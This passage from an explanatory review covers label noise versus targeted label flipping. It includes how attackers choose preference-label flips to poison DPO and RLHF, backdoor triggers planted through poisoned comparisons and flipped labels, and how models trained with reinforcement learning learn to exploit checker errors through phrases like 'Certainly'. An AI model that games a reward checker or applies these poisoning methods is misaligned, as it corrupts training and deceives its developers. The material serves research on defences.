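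The formal privacy guarantee protects much less against a group than against one person. Its strength depends on a setting ε (unrelated to the ε in the planting bound), with smaller values giving stronger privacy. In the simplest form of the guarantee, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1. For 100 people acting together, that limit rises to e^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to matter in practice. Private training therefore raises the number of people a group needs but does not rule out success, and Solanki and colleagues found that groups could still succeed under stricter privacy settings.

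## Do the same limits hold for the labels that train language models?

The same limits largely hold for language models. Random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it, as long as the labels still favor right answers more often than wrong ones. Well-chosen flips can do several times as much damage as the same number of random ones. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the answers that get labeled, so it can learn to write the kind that an automatic checker wrongly accepts, a risk that ordinary classifiers don't face.

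### What a preference label does

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. That choice is a preference label, and flipping it swaps the winner and the loser.

The older way to use these labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages:

1. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that winners score higher than losers.
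2. The language model writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, the reference model.

A reward model is usually trained on the assumption that annotators prefer the first of two answers with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' hidden qualities and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If one answer is better by 2, annotators choose it 88% of the time, so honest annotators disagree even before anyone flips a label.

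Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. For each comparison it calculates

z = β × [log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π₀(loser))],

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the reference model's probability, and β controls how closely training holds the two together. A positive z means that the model has moved towards the winner. The loss is −log σ(z), which is cross-entropy for two classes, so DPO lacks the symmetry that makes some losses tolerant of noise.

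Each comparison pushes the model towards the labelled winner with a strength of 1 − σ(z). When z is 2, a correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.12, while a flipped label pushes the other way with a strength of 0.88. Wrong labels therefore push harder as the model improves. If all honest annotators agree on a comparison and a share η of its labels are flipped, the pushes balance when σ(z) = 1 − η. With β = 1, training then raises the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to 9 times its value in the reference model if 10% of the labels are flipped, but to only 2.3 times if 30% are.

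The model still moves towards the right answer at any flip rate below one half. But while a classifier's accuracy depends only on which answer it ranks first, a language model usually draws its answers at random according to their probabilities, so it gives bad answers more often when the margin between good and bad answers narrows. Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler reported in 2024 that raising the share of wrong preference labels by ten percentage points could lower a language model's win rate, the share of comparisons that its answers win, by 30 points.

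### Flips that add up to a target

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out how an attacker could choose which labels to flip in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They studied log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the weights.

In the example above, flipping the label changed a forward push of 0.12 into a backward push of 0.88, a difference of 1. At z = 0, it would change a forward push of 0.5 into a backward push of 0.5, also a difference of 1. The two strengths always add up to 1, so a flip shifts the gradient (the combined push on the weights) by β times the difference between the two answers' features. In a log-linear model those features stay fixed, so the shift is the same throughout training.

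The attacker can therefore plan the attack without simulating the training run:

1. He picks the weights he wants the model to end up with.
2. He calculates the push that the clean data would exert on a model with those weights.
3. He looks for a set of flips whose shifts add up to the opposite of that push. Training on the altered labels then has no reason to leave his chosen weights.

Suppose the model has two weights and the attacker needs a total shift of (3, 1). Flipping comparison A contributes (2, 0), B contributes (1, 1) and C contributes (0, 2), so flipping A and B gives exactly (3, 1). With thousands of comparisons and hundreds of weights, even deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard in general.

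Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods. One uses lattice mathematics to look for the smallest set of comparisons to flip, but is practical only for small data sets. The other is a greedy method that flips the comparison whose shift aligns most strongly with the shift still needed, subtracts that shift, and repeats until the budget runs out. It ranks comparisons by the strength of the alignment and ignores its sign, so it can choose a flip that pushes the wrong way. A better search might therefore do more damage.

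They also derived limits on any attack of this kind. If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, a flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so a required shift of length 1,000 takes at least 500 flips when β = 1. Diverse comparisons raise the number of flips needed. If each flip contributes a shift of length 1, a hundred flips in the same direction add up to 100, but a hundred at right angles to one another add up to only 10. In the second case, an attacker who needs a shift longer than 10 can't get it from any choice of 100 flips.

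To test the methods, Yang and colleagues used comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a data set built from Reddit posts. They chose seven of 50 comparisons to flip, calculated the resulting target, and ran both methods to recover the hidden flips. Both found all seven, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy one in 0.00014 seconds. This set-up guarantees that a solution exists, which a real attacker can't count on.

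In 2025, Shigeki Kusaka and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of label flips an attack needs. They also developed a method for reducing the flips in an existing attack while keeping its effect. The reduction was largest when the reward model had few features relative to the number of comparisons. This fits the idea that the shifts from individual flips add up, since in that case many different sets of flips can produce the same total.

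### Random and chosen flips on the same data

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) compared random and strategic flipping directly in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They trained a log-linear model on 160,000 SHP comparisons and flipped 30% of the labels in three ways. In the first attack, they flipped labels at random. In the second, called "top-impact", they flipped the labels of comparisons whose two answers differed most in their features. In the third, they used the greedy search, with a target that reverses everything the model had learned from clean training.

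They measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting model's probabilities and those of a model trained on clean labels, using 100 candidate answers for each of 5,000 prompts. Zero means no difference. Random flips produced a divergence of 0.041, top-impact flips 0.155 and targeted flips 0.289. Choosing labels by impact alone therefore had about four times the effect of random flipping, and aiming at a target had about seven times the effect.

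Random flips are weaker partly because the two answers had identical features in about 22% of the comparisons, so flipping those labels did nothing. The text encoder read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and answer together, so long prompts may have left little or no room for the answers. The remaining random flips oppose the average human preference, which weakens what the model learns but can't steer it towards a new goal. An uninformed group that tossed coins would also have to label 60% of the comparisons to flip 30% of the labels.

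The attack needs a large budget to reach such an ambitious target. In a second experiment with 6,000 comparisons from each of three data sets, flipping 5% of the labels left about two-thirds of the required shift uncovered, while flipping 30% left between 10% and 17%. The damage grew roughly in proportion to the budget. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparison data set, the deviation rose from 0.015 at a budget of 5% to 0.120 at 30%. These figures cover only two answers per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those above, and the experiment had no random-flipping baseline.

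These results are for small models built on a frozen text encoder. The deviation also doesn't directly measure how good the answers are. In a full language model, the same kind of formula gives the exact shift that a flipped label causes at any point in training, but that shift changes in size and direction as the model trains, so an attacker can't calculate it once and rely on it.

Evidence from full language models also suggests that attackers do better by carefully choosing which examples to poison. In 2024 Pankayaraj Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked models with about seven billion parameters, using a prompt trigger meant to elicit harmful answers. Earlier attacks on RLHF had needed to poison at least 4% of the data. Pathmanathan's team needed as little as 0.5% when they picked the comparisons with the most influence on DPO. Their attack edited prompts as well as labels, so it wasn't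 purely label flipping.

### Defending DPO

Yang and colleagues designed a defence that ranks all comparisons by how much a flip could shift the gradient. It then discards the top K, whether or not their labels were flipped, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. The attacker can't change the ranking by flipping labels, because the size of the shift doesn't depend on which answer won. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the top ones less weight. Either version can include a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

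The defence discards some good data and may miss some flips. When it removes 30% of the data, the flips it misses can shift the average gradient by at most 0.43 times the largest shift a single comparison can still cause. This guarantee holds for any choice of flips within the budget, including one made by an attacker who knows the defence.

The table compares this defence with others on the 160,000 comparisons. Lower values are better. The clean column shows how each method performs when there is no attack and the developer knows it.

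| Training method | Clean | Random | Top-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Discard top K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Discard top K, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

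Discarding the top K works very well against top-impact flips because it removes all of them, but it removes only 42% of the flips made by the targeted attack. The remaining 112,000 comparisons include about 27,800 flipped ones (25%), and the developer has discarded an equal number of good comparisons. The result is slightly worse than with no defence. Adding the penalty helps a great deal, but the penalty alone provides most of the benefit.

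Even on clean data, the penalty moves the model further from the ordinary DPO solution (0.069) than random flips of 30% of the labels would (0.041). WDPO, which beat the new defence against the targeted attack, moves it further still. With a budget of 5% in the smaller experiment, the penalised methods did worse than plain DPO on all three data sets. For a developer who expects only random errors or a small attack, these defences may do more harm than the flips.

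The correction for random flips, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, shows how much depends on the errors really being random. It replaces the loss on each label with

[(1 − η) × loss on the label − η × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2η).

At a flip rate of 30%, the correction gives every comparison an extra push of 0.75 towards its labelled winner. If the flips are random, 70% of those pushes go the right way and 30% the wrong way, for a net gain of 0.3, which exactly cancels the average harm from the flips. The correction cut the damage from random flips by three-quarters. But when an attacker picks the most important labels to flip, the extra pushes help the attacker, and the correction made this kind of attack nearly four times as damaging.

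### When a program does the labelling

For mathematics and code, developers can replace human judges with a program that compares an answer with a key or runs the code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question and the program gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

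Checkers make mistakes in both directions. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise these with a single number,

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

On average, a right answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. If the checker flips rewards in both directions at the same rate η, J equals 1 − 2η, the same factor by which uniform noise shrinks the gap between two classification rules. As with class-dependent noise, the signal can still be useful when one of the two error rates exceeds one half. For example, if a checker rejects 70% of right answers but accepts only 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

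The analysis treats training as competition between right and wrong answers. If J is positive, wrong answers die out; if J is zero, nothing changes on average; and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as J stays positive, noise changes how long learning takes but not where it ends, which is the distinction in the title. The model must give some right answers at the start, because training can only strengthen answers the model already gives.

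A checker that rejects some right answers can slow the last stage of learning more than one would expect from J. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. When nearly all answers are right and the checker is perfect, that spread is tiny, so GRPO penalizes a rare wrong answer heavily. False rejections keep the spread wide, which weakens the penalty. According to the theory, reducing an already small share of wrong answers a hundredfold takes about ten times as much training with a perfect checker, but a hundred times as much with one that sometimes rejects right answers.

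Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python tasks. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below, but the noisy runs had not caught up after two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that at J = 0.3 the model solved 16.0% of tasks when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. With a perfect checker, it solved 20.8%.

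The survey also shows that models differ greatly in how much random noise they tolerate. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The pattern of flips also matters. In another study, flipping 15% of rewards for whole groups of answers lowered scores by at most two points, while flipping 10% of rewards individually lowered them by three to five.

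If developers know how often a checker errs, they can correct for its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. One adjusts the rewards so that they are right on average, much as a learner can correct statistics for uniform noise. The other reweights the training steps and needs only the rate of false rejections. Both improved results with artificial and real checker errors, and the second was more stable under heavy noise.

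### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The wrong labels in a fixed data set don't change during training. In reinforcement learning, however, the checker grades answers that the model generates, and training makes the model produce more of whatever earns a reward, including wrong answers that the checker accepts. A checker's initial error rate can therefore be a poor guide to the harm it will do.

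Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. The model is right 40% of the time, and 1% of its answers happen to contain the phrase, whether they are right or wrong. J is 0.99, so the checker looks excellent. But answers with the phrase always earn a reward, while the others earn one only 40% of the time, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the checker accepts everything, J is zero, and the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is right.

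Egashira and colleagues ran controlled experiments of this kind, which Gupta and Joshi describe. A checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker instead accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half of the time didn't cause this kind of harm, because it earned too little reward for the model to learn to use it.

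This also happens with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that when another language model acts as the judge, it may approve answers that only sound like the start of reasoning. In one training run, 94% of the outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Average error rates don't show whether a model can exploit a checker's mistakes. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives J values of about 0.90 and 0.50, so both checkers would allow learning if their errors were random. But only the second accepted wrong answers. A model trained with it can learn to exploit those errors without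 an attacker choosing them, because training rewards any answer the checker accepts.

### Rewards that carry no information

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This is unexpected because a reward decided by coin toss has a J of zero, so it shouldn't teach a model anything. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

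Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, which limits how much a training step may change the probability of each word. The limit is relative, typically 20%, so a word with a probability of 0.01 hits the upper limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore blocks more of the increases for unlikely words, and random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. The Qwen model often reasoned by writing code, which was correlated with correct answers, and random rewards made this habit more common. The basic theory in *Rate or Fate?* leaves clipping out, so the finding doesn't contradict it.

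Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often reproduce the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised, correct rewards improved its performance but random ones didn't reliably do so. The two explanations are compatible, because strengthening a model's existing tendencies could also make it more likely to reproduce memorised answers.

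Neither explanation implies that random rewards contain useful information, and the gain doesn't appear in every Qwen model or set-up. Lv and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with a different algorithm, and the model failed to learn when they flipped the rewards for half of the questions.

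## Can random labels protect the people or firms that add them?

Random labels protect people better than they protect firms. A person usually wants to hide one answer, which she gives once, and if she lies with a known probability, nobody else can be sure that answer is true. A firm that sells access to a model wants to hide the rule that produces all its answers. Someone copying the model can ask thousands of questions, and random errors largely cancel out over that many answers.

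### Hiding one answer in a survey

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 to stop people giving evasive answers to sensitive survey questions. Each respondent uses a chance device, such as a spinner, that the interviewer can't see. The result determines whether she tells the truth or gives the opposite answer. The interviewer knows the odds but not the result.

The modern version sets the odds by a privacy level ε, with smaller values giving more privacy. For a yes-or-no question, people tell the truth with probability

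e^ε/(1 + e^ε),

which is 73.1% at ε = 1. The answers then have uniform label noise at a flip rate of 26.9%. A true answer is e^ε times as likely as a false one, so one reply can change the odds about a person by a factor of at most e^ε, or 2.7.

Suppose 10,000 people answer a question about tax evasion in this way, and 20% of them have evaded tax. The expected share of "yes" answers is 0.2 × 73.1% + 0.8 × 26.9% = 36.1%. The interviewer can correct this share for the noise much as a statistical-query learner does, by subtracting the flip rate and dividing by 1 − 2η, which gives (0.361 − 0.269)/0.462 = 20%. Neither answer proves whether a respondent has evaded tax, since the chance is 40% for someone who said "yes" and 8% for someone who said "no".

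This privacy makes the researcher's estimate less precise. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if everyone had answered truthfully. By the rough measure used earlier, n answers carry about as much information as n(1 − 2η)² true ones, so the 10,000 answers here are equivalent to 2,100 true ones, or to 25 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0, every answer is a fair coin toss, so nobody, including the researcher, can learn anything from the answers.

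The same method can protect training labels. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) defines this protection as a guarantee that changing one person's label multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε. The guarantee doesn't cover the inputs, so it suits an advertising firm that already knows which adverts a person saw but not what she bought, or a streaming service that knows what she watched but not whether she liked it. Differentially private training, which also hampers groups that plant signals, usually relies on the platform to add the noise. With randomised response, people can add it themselves before the platform sees their labels.

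### When randomised response is the best method

When a question has two possible answers, no method with the same privacy level is more useful than randomised response. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014) proved this in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* for every privacy level ε and for any measure of usefulness that further processing of an answer can't increase. They argue that every other method with the same guarantee is equivalent to applying randomised response and then scrambling the result further, which can only lose information.

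In randomised response with K possible answers, people tell the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise pick a wrong answer at random. At ε = 1 and ten classes, 23% of labels stay correct. Kairouz and colleagues proved that this method is the most informative only when ε exceeds a threshold that depends on the data. When ε is small, a better method is to sort the possible answers into two groups and have people report only their group, telling the truth with the probability the formula gives for K = 2. In 100 simulated problems with six possible answers, randomised response sometimes achieved as little as 10% of the best possible result, but the better of the two methods always achieved at least 70%.

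Prior knowledge can also help. Suppose a public model looks at a photograph and gives a 50% chance that it shows a cat, a 40% chance that it shows a dog, and a 10% chance for eight other classes together. Ghazi and colleagues' method, RRWithPrior, restricts randomised response to the likeliest answers:

1. For each k, it takes the k likeliest classes and calculates the chance that the released label will be correct, which is e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) times their combined probability.
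2. It keeps the k with the highest chance. At ε = 1, one class gives 50%, two give 66%, three give 53% and all ten give 23%, so it keeps "cat" and "dog".
3. If the true label is one of these, it applies randomised response to the two. If not, it releases one of the two at random.

They proved that, if the prior is accurate, no method with the same ε releases the correct label more often. But a correct label isn't always informative. If the model had given "cat" an 80% chance, the method would have released "cat" whatever the true label was, and the learner would have gained nothing.

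Without a public model, the learner can build its own prior. Ghazi and colleagues applied plain randomised response to one part of the training labels, trained a network on them, and used its predictions as the prior for the rest. Each label is randomised only once, so the privacy guarantee doesn't weaken. The table compares the accuracy of networks trained this way with that of networks trained using plain randomised response. Networks trained on clean labels had an accuracy of 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on CIFAR-100.

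| Data set and privacy level | Labels left correct by plain method | Accuracy, plain method | Accuracy, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 23% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 45% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 4 | 86% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 3 | 17% | 21.0% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 4 | 36% | 46.3% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 97% | 73.6% | 74.1% |

The learned prior helps most when privacy is strict and makes little difference when most labels are correct anyway. The good CIFAR-100 results come at ε = 8, which protects very little because e^8 is about 3,000.

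Later methods reduce some of these weaknesses. *Enhancing Learning with Label Differential Privacy by Vector Approximation* (2024) limits the loss of accuracy with many classes by releasing a noisy list with one entry per class instead of a single label. In a simple version, each entry is a yes or no that is correct 62% of the time at ε = 1, however many classes there are. With 100 classes and the same ε, plain randomised response would release the true label only 2.7% of the time. *BlockRR* (2026) estimates how common each label is from part of the data, then randomises different blocks of labels by different rules. For numerical labels, *GOPHER* (2025), a method for genome studies, builds on a proof that the best approach is to group the values into bins and randomise between them.

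### What the noise doesn't hide

Independent noise protects a person, but it does little to hide facts about the group she belongs to unless that group is small. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 workers whether they would join a strike, using randomised response at ε = 1, and 60% of them would. The employer can't tell which ones, but the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it will almost certainly show majority support. With 20 workers the margin would be 47 points, and the employer would learn almost nothing.

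The workers could hide their level of support by letting one secret coin toss decide whether they all told the truth or all lied. The employer then couldn't tell 60% support from 40%. Respondents could also lie more often than the survey's rules say. In the tax survey, if people secretly told the truth only 60% of the time, the correction would give a rate of 37% instead of 20%. The fabricated records that Beatson and colleagues suggest as self-protection can also mislead a service that doesn't know how users produce them.

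A trained classifier can also reveal what a person's noisy label hides. At ε = 2, only 45% of the CIFAR-10 labels were correct, yet the network trained on them classified 82% of new images correctly. If the inputs were people's public records and the labels were their incomes, the classifier's prediction could be much better evidence of someone's income than her own randomised label. Label differential privacy permits this because it guarantees only that her label made little difference to the classifier, which would have learned nearly the same pattern from everyone else's data.

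Repeated questions can also reveal a person's true answer. If she answers the same question 25 times and spins again each time, her most common answer is the true one about 99% of the time. She can prevent this by randomising once and repeating that answer.

### Random wrong answers against a copier

Firms that sell access to a classifier face the same problem on a larger scale. A customer can send inputs, collect the answers and train a copy on them, which is called model extraction. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) points out that the copier is in effect an active learner, one that chooses which examples to have labelled. This reduces the number of queries needed to copy the model. To find a boundary on a line to within 0.1%, a learner with randomly drawn examples needs on the order of 1,000 labels, but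 one that always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range needs about ten.

Suppose the firm gives a wrong answer with probability ρ, drawn afresh for each query. The copier can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that a copier who needs q correct answers can succeed with

8q ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)²

queries, where δ is the permitted chance that any majority is wrong. For 100 questions, a 10% error rate and δ = 5%, this is about 95 repeats of each question. The bound is generous, since a direct calculation shows that 11 repeats are enough.

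A learner designed for noisy answers can avoid most of the repetition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested one on halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary. At Amazon's prices, copying most of these classifiers cost $0.09 with no defence and $3.65 when the service flipped answers at random. Copying was about 40 times more expensive but still very cheap, and every honest customer received some wrong answers. In a two-class task, the firm can't raise the error rate to one half without making the service useless.

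If a firm always gives the same answer to the same input, right or wrong, a copier can't remove the errors by repeating a question. But the copier can ask about different inputs instead. The errors on different inputs are still independent, so the copier can train on the answers like any other data with uniform noise, though it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many answers as it would without noise. Consistent errors may be worse for honest customers, who can no longer find the right answer by asking again.

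Random label flips don't protect even a parity function from a copier who can choose the queries, although no known fast method can learn parity from random examples with flipped labels. The copier can ask about pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit. If the true answers differ, that bit belongs to the secret subset that determines the parity. At a 10% error rate, each comparison is right 82% of the time, whether or not a repeated query always gets the same error. Comparing 25 different pairs for each bit takes 5,000 queries for a 100-bit parity and recovers the whole subset about 99% of the time.

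### Placing the errors where the copier looks

A firm protects itself better if the chance of a wrong label depends on the input. An active learner mostly queries cases near the decision boundary, so wrong labels there mislead it most. In a two-class task, if the label for a case is wrong at least half the time, taking a majority vote over repeated queries no longer helps.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a defence by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and others in which the firm trains a distribution of accurate halfspaces instead of one, and draws a new halfspace from it for each query. The halfspaces disagree only on borderline cases, so ordinary customers lose little accuracy. On 15 data sets, active learners' error was typically about ten times as large as under other defences, including independent random noise.

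But a copier can get round this defence by giving up active learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that a traditional learner, which doesn't seek out borderline cases, could still extract the halfspace. Most randomly chosen inputs lie far from the boundary, where the firm's answers are nearly always right. To mislead this copier too, the firm would have to give wrong answers on ordinary inputs, the ones its customers care about. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that preventing extraction may require giving up accuracy.

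### Distorting a language model's reasoning

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to copy a "teacher" language model by training on text the teacher wrote, often including its step-by-step reasoning. Each token (a word or part of a word) acts as a label because the student learns to predict it from the text before it. The teacher's owner can therefore poison the student by changing which tokens the teacher picks.

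Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, choose tokens that look natural for the teacher but would harm a student. The owner doesn't know which student the copier will train, so a "proxy" model stands in for it. The method works as follows:

1. The owner measures the proxy's loss on a task such as mathematics, and makes a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly in the direction that increases this loss.
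2. For each possible next token, the owner compares its log-probability under the two copies. Tokens that are likelier under the worse copy get a higher score.
3. The teacher picks its next token at random, after the owner has added λ times the score to each token's log-probability. A larger λ does more harm to students and to the teacher's own answers.

The score works because the relationship is symmetrical. If making the proxy worse raises a token's probability, then training the proxy on that token makes the proxy worse. The owner therefore only has to run two copies of the proxy, instead of simulating a training step for every token in the vocabulary.

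Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its choices more random. The teacher was a seven-billion-parameter model, and the proxy and the student were three-billion-parameter models from different families. To push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation, raising the temperature alone had to reduce the teacher's own accuracy to 20%, while antidistillation sampling left it at 70%. For the same loss of the teacher's usefulness, chosen distortions harmed the student far more than random ones.

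Besides raising the temperature, the researchers added random noise by shuffling the method's scores among the tokens and flipping some of their signs at random. This keeps the size of the distortions but removes the information about what harms a student. They call it a strong baseline, so the comparison with temperature may make random noise look weaker than it is.

Accuracy also understates what honest users lose. In one published example of antidistillation sampling, with the teacher at 71% accuracy, the reasoning about a painter's sales began with stray words such as "fiber" and a refusal to help with sales calculations. The final answer was correct, but the start of the reasoning would have been useless to a customer. When the temperature was raised instead, until accuracy was about the same, the reasoning on that question contained an arithmetic mix-up but stayed readable. At 28% accuracy,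 much of the text from antidistillation sampling was gibberish.

The protection may not last if the copier keeps training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) distilled a student model from a teacher at three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three strengths harmed the student at first. After further training with reinforcement learning, the students poisoned at the two lower strengths almost caught up with one that had learned from undistorted text, and did better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, which left the teacher itself performing very badly. Javaheri and colleagues argue that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a firm to accept. They tested only one student model, with half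 a billion parameters, so larger students might behave differently.

Copiers can also be selective about what they train on. *The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that researchers should test defences against students that give more weight to the most instructive reasoning, which earlier evaluations had not done. For defenders, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to alter only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that the changes are harder to detect and the text stays coherent. That would harm honest readers less, but it also leaves most of the useful reasoning intact for a copier to learn from.

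## How does the learner's response change the comparison?

The usual defences against wrong labels work much better on random flips than on chosen ones, so they widen the gap in damage between the two. A learner can correct for random flips if it knows their rate, or find and delete most of them, but a careful attacker can often get round both defences. Making the training random narrows the gap because it limits how far a small set of flips can move an answer, but it also lowers accuracy somewhat.

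### Correcting the loss

Suppose users wrongly label 30% of spam as "not spam" and 1% of legitimate mail as "spam". If a share s of some kind of mail is really spam, the share labelled "spam" is 0.7s + 0.01(1 − s), or 0.01 + 0.69s. Mail that is half spam gets only 35.5% "spam" labels, so the filter should block any kind of mail with a higher percentage than that. A majority vote would let through mail with 40% "spam" labels, although 57% of it is spam.

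Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, extended this idea to any loss function. Let ρ₁ be the probability that a spam label flips and ρ₀ the probability that a legitimate one does. The corrected loss on a message labelled "spam" is

[(1 − ρ₀) × loss on "spam" − ρ₁ × loss on "not spam"] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

For a message labelled "not spam", the two classes swap places. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. The DPO correction is the special case where both flip probabilities equal η.

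In the example, when a rule correctly calls a spam message "spam" and the loss counts mistakes, the corrected loss is −0.43 if the label is right and 1.01 if it is wrong. These values average to zero over the random flips. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that corrected losses can be negative, and shows that under uniform noise the corrected count of mistakes is the original count rescaled and shifted, so ERM picks the same rule with or without the correction. The correction matters when the classes flip at different rates, or when the learner uses a loss such as cross-entropy.

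Correction can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. Natarajan and colleagues report over 88% accuracy on an artificial two-class task with 40% of the labels flipped, but their reweighting method changes nothing under uniform noise, so that result came from an ordinary SVM. They also tested a corrected loss on six small benchmark data sets, and at a 40% flip rate its accuracy on four of them was within about three percentage points of always guessing the more common class. By the rough measure used earlier, the 263 examples in the smallest of these four sets were then equivalent to only about 11 clean ones.

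The learner also has to estimate the flip rates. Natarajan and colleagues tried several values and kept those that worked best on held-out noisy data. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) trains a model to predict the noisy labels, then uses the lowest probability it assigns to a label on any training example as the estimated rate of flips to that label. If some messages are certainly legitimate, every "spam" label on them is wrong, so the share of them labeled "spam" shows how often legitimate mail gets flipped.

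A chosen set of flips defeats this estimate. If an attacker flips 101 of one spammer's 200 labels and no others, the clearest examples are all labeled correctly, so the learner estimates a flip rate of zero and corrects nothing. Knowing the overall flip rate wouldn't help much. On the line of 100 points, where ten chosen flips moved the boundary from 50 to 69, the uniform correction doesn't change the ranking of the boundaries, so the learner still picks 69. Natarajan and colleagues left adversarially chosen flips to future work.

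### Deleting suspicious examples

Another defence deletes examples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. Suppose a two-class task has 10% uniform noise, and the learner checks each example's 20 nearest neighbours. Far from the boundary between the classes, a correct label differs from about two of the neighbours' labels, and a flipped label differs from about 18. If the learner deletes every example whose label differs from more than half of its neighbours' labels, it removes nearly all the flipped labels there and almost no correct ones.

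The method assumes that wrong labels are a minority in every neighbourhood, but an attacker can break this assumption by placing them together. On the line, the attacker flipped the labels of points 60 to 69. If the learner checks only four neighbours, no example has more than two neighbours with a different label, so the learner deletes nothing. If it checks 20, it deletes nine of the ten flipped points, but also all nine correct points between 51 and 59. Any boundary between 60 and 70 then fits the remaining data perfectly, and the learner still gets 10% to 19% of the line wrong.

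In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested such defences against FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. They flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 (3%) and trained a network on the result. In one attack, the network classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, and in another it classified 94.7% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

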